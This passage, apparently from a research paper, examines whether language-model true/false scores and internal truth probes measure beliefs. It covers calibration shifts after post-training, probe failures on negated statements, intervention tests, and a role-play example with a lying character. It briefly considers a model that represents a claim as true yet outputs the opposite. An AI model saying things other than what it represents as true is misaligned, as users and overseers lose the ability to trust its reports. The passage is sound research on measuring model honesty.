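The base models moved by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six moved too far, by 3.67 to 10.93. For a text with no other evidence either way, the correct scores would be 0.20 and 0.80. Gemma 3 4B's shift of 10.65, if centred on even odds, would take the score from about 0.005 to 0.995.

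The shift also depended on wording, and fell to 5.61 for Gemma 3 4B when the sentence named the human share first. Post-trained models gave more extreme log-odds, so part of the overreaction may be a scaling problem that a higher temperature would correct. But the shift also varied between texts, and a temperature can't correct that. These scores don't change with new information the way a careful judge's probabilities would.

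Uniformity requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects. For a next-token verdict, a score of 0.8 should mean about the same for a question on geography as for one on medicine. A researcher can check this by measuring calibration and AUROC separately for each subject, since an average can hide a failure. For example, after OLMo 2 was trained on news texts, its AUROC with one readout and one question was 0.94 on newspaper segments and 0.34 on chats.

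A single-position reading is least able to meet the standard of use, under which a belief should help determine what the model does. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, if a model represents the fact that umbrellas keep people dry, changing that representation should worsen its advice about what to take out in the rain. A verdict is an output that may result from a belief, but reading it doesn't show that the same state guides anything else the model writes.

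A researcher can partly test whether the score reflects a belief by asking questions that don't mention the claim but whose answers depend on it. If a model gives "This bridge is closed" a score of 0.9 but recommends a route over the bridge, the score has little to do with how the model plans. Agreement between the two answers would support the idea that the score reflects a belief, though the model might have learned each answer separately.

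### Looking inside the model

Because outputs give such limited evidence, Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking at internal states. An economist can test what a person believes by offering a bet and seeing which side they take. A language model can't receive the winnings and may have no preference for winning. But researchers can record every number the network computes, change some of them, and rerun the same input, which they can't do with a person.

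Azaria and Mitchell tried this by training probes on true and false statements and testing them on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method with LLaMA 30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true. The table shows accuracy in percent at layer 56 of 60, for the best of ten probes.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
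|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 82.1 | 76.6 |
| Negations, after training on other subjects without negations | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Negations, after training that included the original statements and the other set's negations | 56.8 | 62.9 |

A probe that detected truth in general should have handled negation. Accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing, so on many statements this probe's output must have depended on the fact mentioned, regardless of the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in plain statements. More varied training data might fix the errors on negated statements, but they doubt that it would remove every other such correlation from the training set.

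Burns and colleagues trained probes without truth labels, by rewarding them for assigning coherent values to related statements. Herrmann and Levinstein report that they found this method fragile too. Coherence is not specific to truth, because what most people believe, or what is true in a fictional world, can also be coherent.

Laubrock's newer results partly answer the objection about negation. A probe fitted to plain statements about cities and tested on negated ones had an AUROC of 0.18 on the OLMo 2 base model and 0.16 on Apertus, so it also scored statements as if the negation weren't there. After supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 0.69 and 0.98. So in at least one model, a single direction in the internal states could work for both plain and negated statements. The failure on LLaMA 30B therefore reflects particular models and training sets and doesn't prove that no truth probe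 can work. But cities are a narrow subject, and at 0.69 the OLMo 2 probe is still far from marking truth consistently.

Other changes of context can also mislead a probe, as negating the question did in Jang and colleagues' experiments. Changes in subject matter similarly misled Laubrock's probes for AI authorship. In the Gemma 3 models, a probe trained on newspaper segments had a median AUROC of about 0.37 on the chats, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so its rankings tended to be reversed. Word-based classifiers trained on other news texts showed the same kind of reversal, so it came from the texts rather than anything peculiar to the network.

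What a probe detects also depends on its position. Post-training changed the internal states most at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. A probe there may simply predict the verdict. A probe on the claim's tokens is further from the answer, but it may detect information that doesn't affect the verdict.

Interventions test whether the model uses what a probe finds. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, altered the states that seemed to encode truth and measured the effect on the probabilities of "True" and "False". Laubrock shifted the states at the answer position along the direction that separated true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the log-odds moved as expected, by 1.07 and 0.36 respectively, which was more than they moved for control directions. The base models showed no clear effect. This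 agrees with the poor answers those models gave, though Laubrock treats the result as a consistency check because the direction at that position nearly coincides with the direction of the answer.

A stronger test would shift the model's representation of the claim and look for effects on tasks other than a true/false question. Herrmann and Levinstein admit this is difficult. An honest speaker and a deceiver both benefit from knowing the truth but use it to say opposite things, so a researcher needs some idea of the model's task before predicting how a change in belief should affect its output.

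### The same claim in a quiz and a role-play

Suppose a model gives "True" a renormalised probability of 0.9 for "The Earth orbits the Sun" in a quiz. A second prompt begins with an instruction to answer as a medieval astronomer who places the Earth at the centre. The probability then falls to 0.2, and the log-odds fall from 2.20 to −1.39. The answer mass is near 1 both times.

Someone who uses the score as Kadavath and colleagues did doesn't need a view about belief. The 0.9 is a good estimate if 90% of quiz claims with that score are true. The 0.2 would be a bad estimate of the chance that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it could be a good forecast of what the astronomer will say. Wagner and Abend's argument leads to the same distinction, since the two prompts set different tasks.

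Under the third rule that Keeling and Street consider, the model would have two credences in the same proposition. A defender of the rule could reply that only prompts asking the model itself to affirm or deny a claim should count, which rules out the astronomer prompt. But somebody would then have to decide which prompts those are, and the quiz prompt might also put the model in a role, that of a student who wants full marks.

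The two scores are incoherent by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards if both are supposed to measure one belief. The remedy would be to look for an internal state that marks the claim as true under both prompts and that the model uses in both. At least three explanations could account for the scores, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Truth probe during the role-play | Answer when asked to leave the role aside |
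|---|---|---|
| The model judges the claim true and writes what the astronomer would say | Stays on the true side | Returns to about 0.9 |
| The role changes the judgement itself | Moves to the false side | May stay low |
| The model has no stable judgement | Varies with the wording | Varies with the wording |

The easiest way to test whether the role caused the gap between the two contexts is to reword the quiz question. If ten equivalent versions give scores from 0.2 to 0.95 with no role in the prompt, sensitivity to wording is enough to explain the gap. If all ten stay near 0.9, the role is responsible.

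Asking the model to leave the role aside is also easy, but a return to 0.9 is limited evidence that the model kept its judgement during the role-play. The request is a new prompt, and the model could answer it from scratch. A probe can take a reading during the role-play itself. To meet the objections above, its training data should include plain and negated claims under several roles, and the test should use roles and subjects absent from that data.

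For a probe on the claim's own tokens, the role instruction has to come before the claim, because in these networks the states at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the claim came first, its states would be the same in both conditions, and so would the probe's value, however strongly the role affected the answer.

An intervention could then test whether the model uses this representation to answer. The researcher pushes the claim's states towards "false" along the probe's direction, and also applies random shifts of the same size as a control. If the quiz answer depends on the representation, it should move towards "False". The astronomer's answer should barely change, because his view doesn't depend on the facts. A third character who always lies makes the test more demanding. If the model works out whether the claim is true and then reverses the answer for the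 liar, the same push should make the liar more likely to say "True". If the push moved all three answers towards "False", it would more likely be favouring the word "False" than changing a judgement about the Earth.
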